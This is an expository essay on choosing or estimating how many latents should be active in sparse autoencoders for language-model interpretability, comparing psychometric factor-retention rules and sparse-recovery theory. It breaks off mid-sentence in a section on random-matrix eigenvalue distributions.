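# Estimating how many latents should be active when decomposing neural network activations

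## What is being counted: dimensions, dictionary size and active latents

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and revises that list at every layer. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector, and the model's design fixes its length, d. Researchers want to read from this vector what the model is representing, but the individual numbers rarely correspond to anything recognisable. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

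A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that people can understand the result. Whoever trains the SAE must decide how many directions can be active at once. Psychologists and statisticians face a similar-sounding decision when they choose how many factors to extract from a set of test scores, or how many principal components to keep. Over decades they have developed rules for this, called retention criteria, but these mostly count something different, so it mostly doesn't make sense to borrow them for SAEs.

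### Features, superposition and the autoencoder

SAE research usually assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The activation vector at a token is then the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the sum at the token "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A feature is a direction that the network itself uses in this way, and the full list of features is not known for any real model.

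A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. Interference stays small as long as few features are active together. Undoing superposition means working out thousands of feature values from a few hundred numbers. This is generally impossible because there are more unknowns than equations. Bricken and colleagues point out that it becomes possible only because the features are sparse, meaning that most of the unknowns are zero.

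An SAE attempts this with two linear maps and a nonlinearity σ between them. For an activation vector x,

a = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Da + b

Here E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, and b and c are vectors of constants. The code a has m entries, one for each column of D, and m is the dictionary size. Each latent consists of a column of D, which gives its direction, and the corresponding entry of a, which gives how strongly it is active on this input. The number of non-zero entries in a is the L0, written k, and papers usually report it as an average over inputs. A latent may or may not match a feature, and the usefulness of the decomposition depends on how often latents do.

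Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large sample of activation vectors (8 billion of them, for Bricken and colleagues) to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(a)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S(a), weighted by the coefficient λ, that grows as the code becomes less sparse. Many designs add a third term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

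### How each design arrives at a k

SAE designs differ mainly in σ and S, and these differences determine whether the trainer chooses k or finds out what it is afterwards.

Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and took S to be the L1 norm, which for a non-negative code is the sum of its entries. A larger λ pushes more entries to zero. The trainer picks λ, trains the SAE and then measures k. The L1 norm penalises the size of the active entries as well as their number, so it shrinks entries that should stay large. Penalising the count of active latents would avoid this, but the count changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training.

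JumpReLU SAEs avoid this problem. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives each latent its own threshold θ. Below θ the output is zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged. The loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, and the thresholds are trained with an approximate gradient that uses inputs close to θ. The paper's derivation shows that the expected loss stops improving when the benefit to reconstruction from a latent at its threshold equals λ. So k is the number of latents whose benefit to reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

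TopK uses no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so every input gets the same k regardless of its content. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) let the number vary between inputs by keeping the n × k largest entries across a batch of n inputs. With a batch size of 4,096 and k = 32, that is 131,072 entries per batch. Some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The very low counts came largely from the marker at the start of each text, where there is little to represent. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces the pooling, so the code for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch.

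The four designs are more similar than they look. *Priors in Time* (2025) treats TopK and BatchTopK as constrained optimisation problems, in which the constraint on the number of active latents acts like a penalty on activity. TopK amounts to a separate penalty for each input, adjusted until exactly k latents remain active. BatchTopK uses one penalty for the whole batch, adjusted until the average is k. With L1 and JumpReLU, the trainer chooses the strength of the penalty, and the number of active latents depends on that choice.

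The sparsity penalty λ is hard to set in practice. To match BatchTopK SAEs with k of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues gave their JumpReLU SAEs a λ of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Gemma thus needed a λ five times as large as GPT-2's at k = 16, but only 1.25 times as large at k = 64, so a good λ for one network is a poor guide to the next. Anyone searching for λ also still has a target k in mind, so both the direct and indirect designs require deciding how many latents should be active.

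### The factor model

Factor analysis starts from people and questionnaires. Let x now be one respondent's answers to a set of items, each expressed as a distance from the average answer. The model is

x = Λf + ε

The vector f holds the respondent's scores on a small number r of unobserved factors. The matrix Λ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is linked to each factor, and ε is the part specific to each item, including error.

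*Development and Evaluation of Innovation Scales for Mail-Based Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Self-Collection* describes a questionnaire with two factors, how advantageous respondents find a home sampling kit and how complicated they find it. The advantage items load between 0.57 and 0.75 on the first factor, the complexity items load between 0.51 and 0.75 on the second, and no item loads above 0.3 on the factor it was not written for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advantage item has loadings of 0.7 and 0.1, and that a respondent scores 1.2 on advantage and −0.5 on complexity. The model predicts an answer 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.79 standard deviations above average, and the actual answer differs from this by the error ε.

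That study in fact extracted its two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which is closely related to factor analysis. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue. PCA has no separate ε, so it mixes the variance unique to single items with the variance that items share. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* calls PCA a descriptive reduction technique and factor analysis a measurement model, but adds that the two often give similar results in practice.

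In both methods, rotating the factors within the space they span, and rotating the loadings to match, leaves the fit unchanged. The data alone therefore don't seem to determine whether the factors are "advantage" and "complexity" or two blends of them. Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who developed the multiple-factor version of factor analysis, proposed choosing the rotation that puts the most zeros in the factor matrix. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes his demand for "the smallest number of non-vanishing entries in each row" of that matrix, where each row is a test. He called this pattern simple structure. The questionnaire above comes close to it, since each item belongs mostly to one factor.

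### Three counts

The number of dimensions, the dictionary size and the number of active latents are three different quantities. The number of factors is easy to confuse with the number of active latents because the factor equation and the SAE's decoder have almost the same form.

The rank of the data is the number of dimensions that the vectors span. It cannot exceed d, the dimension of the activation space, however many features the network stores. The dictionary size m is the number of directions available across all inputs, and k is the number in use on one input.

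A two-dimensional example shows how the three counts differ. Three arrows start at the origin, 120 degrees apart, and each data point lies along one of them. The data span two dimensions, the dictionary has three directions, and each point uses one, so the rank is 2, m is 3 and k is 1. If each point is instead a sum of two arrows, k rises to 2 while the rank and m stay the same. At a more realistic scale, the synthetic benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per input. The rank there can be at most 768, which is far below the number of features and far above the average number active.

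A psychometric factor count corresponds to m. It is the number of columns r of Λ, just as m is the number of columns of D, and a retention criterion is a way to choose that number. Nothing in the classical model corresponds to k, because every respondent has a score on every factor. In *Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling*, for example, each test taker's traits follow a normal distribution, while each statement's vector of loadings has a single non-zero entry. A normally distributed score is almost never exactly zero, so each respondent has r non-zero scores.

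| | Factor analysis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | A respondent | A token |
| What is measured | Answers to the items | The d numbers in the activation vector |
| Directions | Columns of Λ | Columns of D |
| Number of directions | r, the number of factors | m, the dictionary size |
| Weights for one observation | Factor scores, all non-zero | Latent activations, about k non-zero |
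| Where the zeros lie | In the loadings | In the activations |

The same holds when the respondents are AI models. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) runs a factor analysis on the models' behaviour and gives each model a standardised score on every factor. Even methods that build in exact zeros can put them in the loadings rather than in the respondents' scores. The sparse factor model in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) multiplies each loading by an on/off switch, with one switch for each pair of factor and measured variable.

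Rohe and Zeng study factor models whose scores can be mostly zero, which is much closer to the SAE's situation. They prove that any non-constant variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has heavier tails than a normal distribution. If the scores are independent and heavy-tailed in this sense, the rotation problem goes away, and Varimax, the standard rotation method, can find the true factors. In 300,000 *New York Times* articles, they kept eight components because of a gap in the sequence of singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues, up to scale). That gap was used to choose the total number of components, but it gives no information about how many of the eight a typical article draws on.

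Even r and m correspond only in their roles. Factor analysts look for fewer factors than items, whereas an SAE normally has far more latents than dimensions. For example, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents.

### Is k a setting or an estimate?

The choice of k affects what an SAE's latents mean. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if k is too small, training causes feature mixing, in which features that tend to occur together, or tend to avoid each other, are blended into the direction of a single latent. Their example is a latent for French poetry that has a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects rarely appear together. Someone who trusts the label "French poetry" would misjudge what makes the latent fire, and steering a model by adding the latent's direction to its activations would change several features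 at once.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines which latents disappear when a prompt adds compatible adjectives to a noun. It notes that in a TopK SAE, which has a hard limit on the number of active latents, any newly active latent forces another one off. When a latent disappears in such an SAE, a reader can't tell whether the network dropped the concept or other latents displaced it.

Most researchers have treated k as a matter of preference, since a small k gives short, readable descriptions and a large k gives accurate ones. Gao and colleagues developed this view furthest, fitting a formula for the reconstruction error of SAEs on GPT-4 as a function of dictionary size and k. The part of the error that a larger dictionary cannot remove falls smoothly, by about 6 per cent with each doubling of k, so no single k stands out. Other researchers train SAEs at a range of values. *Does higher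 interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for example, uses six levels of L0, from about 50 to about 820.

Gao and colleagues did not think that reconstruction was the goal. They observed that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly, by keeping a latent for every possible vector, and reveal nothing about the network. Raising k had mixed effects on their other measures. It made latents harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens, but made it easier to find a latent that matched a known concept, until k came close to d and concept matching got worse too. We would expect this rise and fall in concept matching if the right k were in between, but it is weak evidence, since an SAE with almost as many active latents as dimensions can reconstruct its input without finding any structure.

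Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the opposite position. If a network has features, some number of them is active on an average input, which they call the true L0. They argue that an SAE with a different k gets the features wrong, even if it reconstructs activations well, and that the wrong SAE scores better on the usual curves when k is too low. *SoftSAE* (2026) complicates the choice between the two views. Its SAE learns how many latents to use on each input and tends to use more on complex ones, so a single k could at best be the average of these counts.

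An estimate of k can be right or wrong only if something in the network determines the correct value. Otherwise, k is just a setting whose best value depends on what the user wants from the SAE, and no statistical criterion can discover it.

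## When a true sparsity level exists

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can calculate the true L0 exactly in a synthetic model because they control how its activations are generated. Each feature has a fixed direction, and each activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by a random positive strength. With five features, each active on 40 per cent of inputs, the true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2.

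A real network has a true L0 in this sense only if it meets three conditions. Its activations must be sums of directions that stay the same across inputs. Each feature must be clearly on or off. The sparse description must also be unique, because if another set of directions gives the same activations with a different count, there is no basis in the activations for calling either count correct.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main synthetic model, each vector has only one description because all the directions are perpendicular. Superposition removes this guarantee. If the three arrows in the earlier two-dimensional example, here called A, B and C, have equal lengths, they cancel when added together, so A + B is the same point as −C. If strengths can be negative, this point has one description with two arrows and another with one. An SAE with a ReLU doesn't allow negative strengths, which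 rules out −C. But A + B + C is still zero, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder of any kind can distinguish an input where all three arrows are active from one where none are.

### Uniqueness when the directions are known

Signal-processing researchers began with an easier problem, in which they know the dictionary D. Given an activation x, they look for the code a with the fewest non-zero entries that satisfies Da = x. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the conditions under which this code is unique.

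The sharpest condition uses the spark of the dictionary D, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero, with weights not all zero. The three arrows have a spark of 3. If a code has fewer than spark(D)/2 non-zero entries, every other code for the same activation has more non-zero entries.

To prove this, suppose that a and a′ are different codes for x. Then D(a − a′) = 0, so the columns of D corresponding to the non-zero entries of a − a′ are linearly dependent, and there must be at least spark(D) of them. But a − a′ has at most as many non-zero entries as a and a′ combined. So if a has fewer than spark(D)/2 non-zero entries, a′ must have more than spark(D)/2.

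The spark is at most d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent. Columns of independent random normal numbers reach this maximum with probability 1. For a learned dictionary, finding the spark means searching through subsets of columns, which takes too much computation at any realistic size. A single linear dependence among a few columns can also make the spark very small. If one feature's direction were exactly the sum of two others, the spark would be at most 3, and the theorem would cover only inputs with a single active feature.

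Coherence is much easier to compute. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two different columns. A theorem of Donoho and Elad guarantees that a code is the sparsest one if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

If a weighted sum of unit-length columns is zero, the other columns must cancel the one with the largest weight, so their overlaps with it must add up to at least 1. Each overlap is at most μ, so there must be at least 1/μ other columns. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and half of that is the bound. Under the same condition, two fast methods are certain to find the sparsest code: orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time, and basis pursuit, which minimises the L1 norm.

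### A million directions in 2,304 dimensions

Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have d = 2,304 dimensions. Suppose the model stored m = 1,000,000 features in random directions. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, but with about 500 billion pairs, the largest overlap is far higher. The usual approximation for it, √(4 ln m / d), gives μ ≈ 0.155. (A more exact calculation gives about 0.146, which leads to the same answer.) Then (1 + 1/0.155)/2 ≈ 3.7, so the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 3. The spark is 2,305, so the spark condition guarantees uniqueness up to k = 1,152.

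The gap is so large because the coherence bound has to hold even if every pair of directions overlaps as much as the worst pair and all these overlaps add together. In a random dictionary, nearly all the overlaps are several times smaller than the largest, and their signs vary. The bound therefore shows only that no seven of the million directions can cancel, when in fact no 2,304 of them can.

Spreading the directions more evenly would not help much. When a dictionary has far more directions than dimensions, μ cannot be much below 1/√d, so for d = 2,304 the coherence bound cannot guarantee more than k = 24. SAE researchers mostly use larger values of k, often from about 50 to several hundred.

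Bruckstein and colleagues also tested typical inputs. They used a random dictionary of 200 directions in 100 dimensions and generated codes with random positions and normally distributed strengths. The coherence was 0.424, so the coherence bound covered only k = 1, while the spark condition covered k up to 50. Over 100 trials at each k, both fast methods recovered the right code for k up to 26.

In large random dictionaries the change from success to failure is abrupt. When m is much larger than d, basis pursuit almost always finds the sparsest code if k is below

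d / (2 ln(m/d))

and almost always fails if k is above it. For a million directions in 2,304 dimensions this threshold is about 190.

| Guarantee | Largest k, 200 directions in 100 dimensions | Largest k, a million directions in 2,304 dimensions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 | 3 | Every input, and fast methods find the code |
| Typical case | about 26, by experiment | about 190, by formula | Nearly all random inputs, with a fast method |
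| Spark | 50 | 1,152 | Every input, but possibly only by exhaustive search |

When L0 is between 190 and 1,152, the sparsest code is unique but basis pursuit usually fails to find it, so a true L0 in that range would exist but be of little use.

The typical-case threshold is the most relevant one for SAEs, and it is fairly encouraging. SynthSAEBench has an average of 34 active features, well below its typical-case threshold of about 125. The coherence bound could guarantee no more than k = 14, even with ideally spread directions. The typical-case threshold also doesn't seem to depend on the kind of random matrix. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009) reports the same thresholds for several very different kinds, based on millions of trials.

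A trained network is not random, however. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which correlated features form clusters with partly aligned directions. If language models do this too, the features that overlap most are often active together, and the threshold for random dictionaries would be too optimistic.

The network also has to read out its own features, and it can't run basis pursuit. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to k² to read out every combination of k active features accurately. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a width of 2,304 would allow a k of about 48. This is only a rough guide, since a network that only needs to be accurate on average could have more active features. But it is a reason to expect tens of active features rather than a thousand.

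### Learning the directions as well

Nobody knows the dictionary of a real language model, so the dictionary's directions have to be unique as well as the codes. If two different dictionaries both give sparse codes for the same activations, they may imply different values of k.

In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) studied finding the dictionary whose codes have the smallest total L1 norm. They call a dictionary locally identifiable if it is a local minimum of this objective, so that small changes to its directions increase the norm. They proved that if the directions form a basis with low enough coherence, and features switch on independently at random, the true dictionary is very likely to be locally identifiable from about K log K samples, where K is the number of features. Earlier approaches needed combinatorially many samples. For a million features, K ln K is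 about 14 million, up to a constant factor. SAEs are often trained on billions of activations, so they would probably have enough data if the same scaling held in superposition.

*Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) gives a nearly exact limit for local identifiability. The true dictionary remains a local minimum as long as the average number of active features is below the order of 1/μ², but generally not when the number is higher. In one example, two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7 and each is active 20 per cent of the time. About 32 per cent of the points have one active feature and lie exactly along one of two lines, while 4 per cent have both and lie elsewhere. The directions can be identified from these lines despite the stray points and the strong overlap. As more features become active at once, fewer points lie along such lines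 and the evidence for the directions weakens.

These results have three limitations that matter for k. The most serious is that Wu and Yu's theorems, and Gribonval and Schnass's probabilistic theorem, require as many features as dimensions, which excludes superposition. With a square, invertible dictionary, each activation has exactly one code, so only the directions are uncertain, whereas in superposition the codes are ambiguous too. Wu and Yu say that earlier work on larger dictionaries required k to be on the order of 1/μ, which is about 6 for the million random directions.

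There may also be other local minima. Some are harmless, since reordering the directions or reversing their signs gives an equivalent dictionary with the same k. But a search that starts far from the true dictionary could settle on one that isn't equivalent and has a different k. Experiments are needed to find out what trained SAEs do in practice.

Finally, the theorems assume that features switch on independently, or in random sets of a fixed size. If two features were instead always active together, with their strengths in a fixed ratio, a single direction could replace both without changing any activation, and k would fall by one whenever they were active. The process that generated the data would still have a true L0, but we could not recover it from any amount of data. Concepts in text are rarely perfectly correlated like this, but many are strongly correlated, and it is unclear how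 strong the correlations can be before features in superposition stop being identifiable.

### Noise and small strengths

The uniqueness theorems for known directions assume that Da equals x exactly. Real activations are unlikely to be exact sums of a few directions. If even a little random noise is added to an activation built from 34 features, the sparsest code that reproduces the result exactly will typically need d non-zero entries.

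The obvious remedy is to accept any code that comes within some distance δ of the activation, and to look for the sparsest one. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, note that the search for sparse codes is unstable under noise in general, and prove that it becomes stable when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. In the version that Bruckstein and colleagues give, the true code a has k non-zero entries, k is below the coherence bound, and â is any sparsest code within the tolerance. Then

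‖â − a‖² ≤ 4δ² / (1 − μ(2k − 1))

With μ = 0.155 and k = 3, the two codes differ by at most about 4.2δ.

Two codes can be this close and still have different counts, because a strength near zero can be present in one and absent from the other. Recovering the right set of features takes a stronger condition, in which a_min is the smallest non-zero strength:

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 − δ/(μ a_min)

In the same example with k = 3, orthogonal matching pursuit is guaranteed to find the right set only if the weakest active feature is about nine times as large as δ. This guarantee is pessimistic, like the other coherence results. When Bruckstein and colleagues added noise with a tenth of the signal's norm to their 100-dimensional experiment, both methods still gave stable answers for k up to 15, compared with exact recovery for k up to 26 without noise.

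Noise weakens the spark condition much more. A million directions contain so many sets of 1,152 that, by a rough count, another set would approximate almost any activation vector to within about 0.02 per cent. The guarantee up to k = 1,152 therefore holds only for activations with practically no noise.

### Lopes on unknown sparsity

Compressed sensing recovers a sparse signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Its theory usually treats the number of non-zero entries as known, but in practice it is unknown. In *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, Lopes (2012) set out to estimate this number without assuming that the signal is sparse.

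Recovering the signal and counting its non-zero entries is not enough to estimate sparsity, because recovery methods usually need a sparsity level, or a penalty that determines one, before they can run. Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, warns that counting afterwards risks circular reasoning. TopK SAEs are an extreme case, since an average of k active latents only reflects the trainer's choice of k. The 2012 paper also points out that even an estimate very close to the true signal can have a very different number of non-zero entries.

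The count itself is also a poor target. If none of a signal's p entries is exactly zero, the count is p, however small most of them are. Lopes shows that no continuous function can serve as a useful upper limit on the count, since the only one that always stays at or above it, without exceeding p, is p itself. A measure that is stable under small changes therefore has to be a lower bound. The one that Lopes proposes is

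s(a) = ‖a‖₁² / ‖a‖₂²

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖a‖₂² is the sum of their squares. It does not change when all the entries are rescaled, and it equals the count exactly when the non-zero entries all have the same size.

Suppose a code has three strengths of 10 and twenty of 0.1. The count is 23. The sum of the strengths is 32 and the sum of their squares is 300.2, so s = 1024/300.2 ≈ 3.4. Most people would say this code has three important entries, which is much closer to s than to the count.

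But s depends on how even the strengths are, as well as how many there are. Three real features with strengths of 10, 5 and 1 give s ≈ 2.0. If many features are active and their strengths follow a normal distribution centred on zero, as in Wu and Yu's model, s is about 64 per cent of the true count. Using s to choose k for an SAE would therefore tend to give too low a value.

A stable measure also helps only if there is a gap between large and small strengths. One of Lopes's illustrations is a signal whose entries fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 100 entries, s is about 16. Extending the signal to a million entries raises s to about 126, even though every new entry is less than a hundredth of the largest. Such a signal has no natural place to stop counting, even with a stable measure.

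Lopes's method for estimating s would be hard to apply to a network because the experimenter has to choose the weights used to measure the signal. The method takes two sets of random measurements of the same signal, one with weights from a Cauchy distribution to estimate the L1 norm and one with normally distributed weights to estimate the L2 norm. It needs few measurements, and its precision doesn't depend on the length of the signal. But Lopes proves that fixed measurements cannot replace random ones when there are fewer measurements than entries in the signal.

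In a network, training has fixed the measurement weights, and nobody knows what they are. Suppose the feature directions behave like vectors of random normal numbers. An activation vector then provides measurements for estimating the L2 norm but none for estimating the L1 norm. If the directions are unknown, one strong feature and fifty weaker ones with the same combined L2 norm would produce activation vectors with the same distribution. A single activation therefore contains no information about k, and any evidence has to come from comparing many activations that share a dictionary.

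### Effective counts in networks

The 2015 paper places s in a family of measures. Divide each absolute strength by the total, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities, and call them π₁, π₂ and so on. For most values of q,

s_q(a) = (Σ πᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

This measure is the ordinary count at q = 0 and the ratio s at q = 2. Its limit as q approaches 1 is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ), and its limit for large q is the sum of the strengths divided by the largest one. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a community. A larger q gives less weight to small entries. For the code with three strengths of 10 and twenty of 0.1, the measure is 23 at q = 0, 4.3 at q = 1, 3.4 at q = 2 and 3.2 in the limit of large q. Someone still has to choose q, although every choice from 1 upwards gives a similar answer in this example.

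Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the entropy version to measure superposition. They train an SAE, add up each latent's activation over a dataset, and convert the totals into shares. They take the exponential of the shares' entropy as the number of effective features, then divide it by the number of neurons. In toy models where the true degree of superposition was known, their measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

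Because they pool the activations before taking the entropy, this number corresponds to m rather than k. If the three arrows are equally common, the effective number of features is 3 whether each point lies along one arrow or is the sum of two. Applying the formula to each input separately and then averaging would give something closer to k. But the codes would still come from an SAE whose sparsity penalty someone had already chosen, so the estimate would have the same circularity that Lopes describes.

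### The weakest condition

The coherence bound understates how many features can be active while the sparse description remains unique. If a language model has tens of active features per token, typical-case results make it plausible that only one sparse description fits, at least when the feature directions are known. Much less has been proved about unknown directions in superposition, but the existing results give little reason to think uniqueness fails there.

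Some features are known to violate the condition that directions stay fixed, such as those that follow a curve instead of a line. A count could still be meaningful for the part of the activation that does consist of fixed directions.

The condition least likely to hold in language models is probably that each feature is clearly on or off. The synthetic models have exact zeros by design. Language-model training normally has no term that pushes a feature's strength to exactly zero, and Bruckstein and colleagues remark that real data rarely have codes with many strict zeros. A clear gap between the strengths of active features and everything else would be enough. If the strengths decrease smoothly, k depends on the chosen cutoff.

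The strongest reply is that the network itself may set a threshold for when a feature is active. A later neuron that reads a feature through a ReLU with a negative bias outputs zero for any value below a threshold, and Shi and colleagues describe toy models that suppress small interference in this way. A feature below the threshold would then be off for that neuron. But other neurons could have different thresholds for the same feature. A count defined this way would depend on how the network uses its activations, so estimating it would require looking at the later layers as well as the activations themselves.

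## Eigenvalue rules and what superposition hides from them

Any estimate of k has to draw on many activations. The simplest way to pool them is a covariance matrix, which records how much each of the d numbers varies and how much each pair varies together. Psychologists pool questionnaire answers the same way, usually after rescaling every item to a variance of 1, which turns the covariances into correlations. The best-known retention criteria all start from the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix.

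The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix for p items add up to p, so their average is 1. If the items are all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1. Correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 and others below it. Suppose eight items measure two uncorrelated factors, with four items per factor, each loading 0.8 on its own factor. A formula in *An empirical Kaiser criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) then gives two eigenvalues of 1 + 3 × 0.8² = 2.92 and six of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Anyone who saw these numbers would keep two factors. With weaker loadings and a limited number of respondents, the boundary between eigenvalues to keep and eigenvalues to discard is less obvious, and the rules differ in where they put it.

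### Four rules

Kaiser's rule, from 1960, keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1, on the intuition that a real dimension should explain more variance than a single item. Kaiser also showed that a factor's scores have positive reliability only if its eigenvalue is above 1. The rule extends Louis Guttman's 1954 theorem that the number of eigenvalues above 1 is a lower limit on the number of factors needed to account for the correlations. According to *Comparison of three computational procedures for solving the number of factors problem*, Guttman warned that the theorem applied to whole populations and did not account for sampling error. In a sample, chance correlations push about half of the eigenvalues above 1 even if there are no factors.

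Kaiser's rule is also arbitrary near the boundary. *Determining the Number of Factors to Retain in EFA* (Ledesma and Valero-Mora, 2007) remarks that it makes little sense to call a factor with an eigenvalue of 1.01 major and one with 0.99 trivial. Kaiser reported that the number of components kept is usually between a sixth and a third of the number of items, so it depends heavily on the length of the questionnaire. Most statistical packages still use the rule by default.

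In Cattell's scree test, from 1966, the analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order, looks for the last sharp drop before the line levels off, and keeps the components above it. A plot may have several sharp drops or none, and analysts with different training read the same plot differently.

In Velicer's 1976 test, the analyst removes the first component from every item, computes the correlations between what is left of the items, and averages their squares. The analyst repeats this with two components removed, then three, and keeps the number of components that gives the smallest average. In the eight-item example, the average squared correlation starts at 0.176 and is 0.048 after removing two components. Removing a third raises it to at least 0.086, so the test keeps two. The average rises because the third component takes away variance that isn't shared, and the little that remains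 in the affected items is more strongly correlated.

Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those of random data that have the same number of respondents and items but no factors. Horn simulated uncorrelated normal variables. A later version, which Dobriban (2019) describes in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, shuffles the real data instead. It starts with a table that has a row for each respondent and a column for each item, and shuffles each column separately. Each item keeps its own set of answers, but the answers in a row no longer come from the same person. The method computes the singular values of the shuffled table and repeats this with several new shuffles. It keeps the first component if its singular value in the real data is larger than a chosen percentile, often the 95th, of the largest singular values from the shuffled tables. It compares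 the second singular value with the second from each shuffled table in the same way, and continues until a component fails.

Shuffling works because it breaks up factors but leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged, since the noise in each item is independent of the noise in the others. A factor produces a pattern across many columns, and shuffling scatters this pattern until it looks like noise too. The largest singular value of the shuffled table is therefore a good estimate of how large a component noise alone can produce. Comparing an SAE with one trained on a randomly initialised network relies on similar logic.

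### How often the rules are right

The best-known comparison is a 1986 simulation by Zwick and Velicer. They drew five samples at each of two sample sizes from 48 correlation matrices with known numbers of components, giving 480 datasets. The matrices varied in the number of items and components and in the strength of the loadings. In Ledesma and Valero-Mora's summary, parallel analysis was the most accurate rule and the least sensitive to these differences. Velicer's test was also accurate in many conditions, but gave too few components when loadings were low and each component had few items. The scree test tended to give slightly too many, and Kaiser's rule gave far too many.

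Davey and Dai (2020), in *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms*, ran a larger comparison. They wanted to group patterns of missing survey answers, so their variables recorded only whether an answer was present. They simulated 108 conditions 1,000 times each, with one to ten components, three to ten items per component, and samples of 100, 250 or 1,000 people. Before conversion to yes-or-no values, items correlated at 0.7 if they shared a component and 0.3 otherwise.

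| Rule | Correct number of components |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 87.8% |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 79.3% |
| Kaiser's rule | 73.3% |
| Profile likelihood | 67.4% |

Braeken and van Assen proposed the empirical Kaiser criterion, which adjusts the eigenvalue threshold for sample size and for the variance explained by earlier components, but keeps it at 1 or above. Profile likelihood is an automated scree test that splits the eigenvalues into a large group and a small group at the point where the split fits best. This method was reliable with one component, but with ten it reached 95 per cent accuracy in only one condition.

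The accuracy of parallel analysis depended on sample size, which the averages don't show. With 1,000 people, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time in all 36 conditions, but with 100 people it was that accurate in only 14. Kaiser's rule also did much better here than its reputation suggests, probably because correlations of 0.7 within a component make the components easy to separate.

Nobody knows the right number of factors in real data, and the rules can disagree widely. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) analysed 21 measurements of the source code of Apache Maven, a tool for building software, across about 1,000 classes (units of code). The paper's theory had six factors, including size, cohesion and two kinds of coupling. Kaiser's rule gave five, the scree plot had bends at two, four and seven, and parallel analysis gave 21, the maximum possible.

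Eight of those 21 factors had negative eigenvalues, which is possible because the factor-analytic version of the method replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimates of the variance that each item shares with the others. The last factor had an eigenvalue of −0.178, and the program kept it because the corresponding eigenvalue from random data was lower, at −0.201. Ralph and colleagues attributed the result to the size of the dataset. They tried seven factors, found that one had only two measurements, and settled on six. The rules only narrowed the range, and the final number came from the theory and from whether the factors made sense. Training data for SAEs can easily have half a million times as many observations as their dataset.

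### The edge of the noise

Random-matrix theory explains why sample size has this effect. Suppose that N people answer p unrelated items, so that every eigenvalue in the population is 1. When N and p are both large, the sample eigenvalues follow the Marčenko–Pastur distribution, which spreads them between

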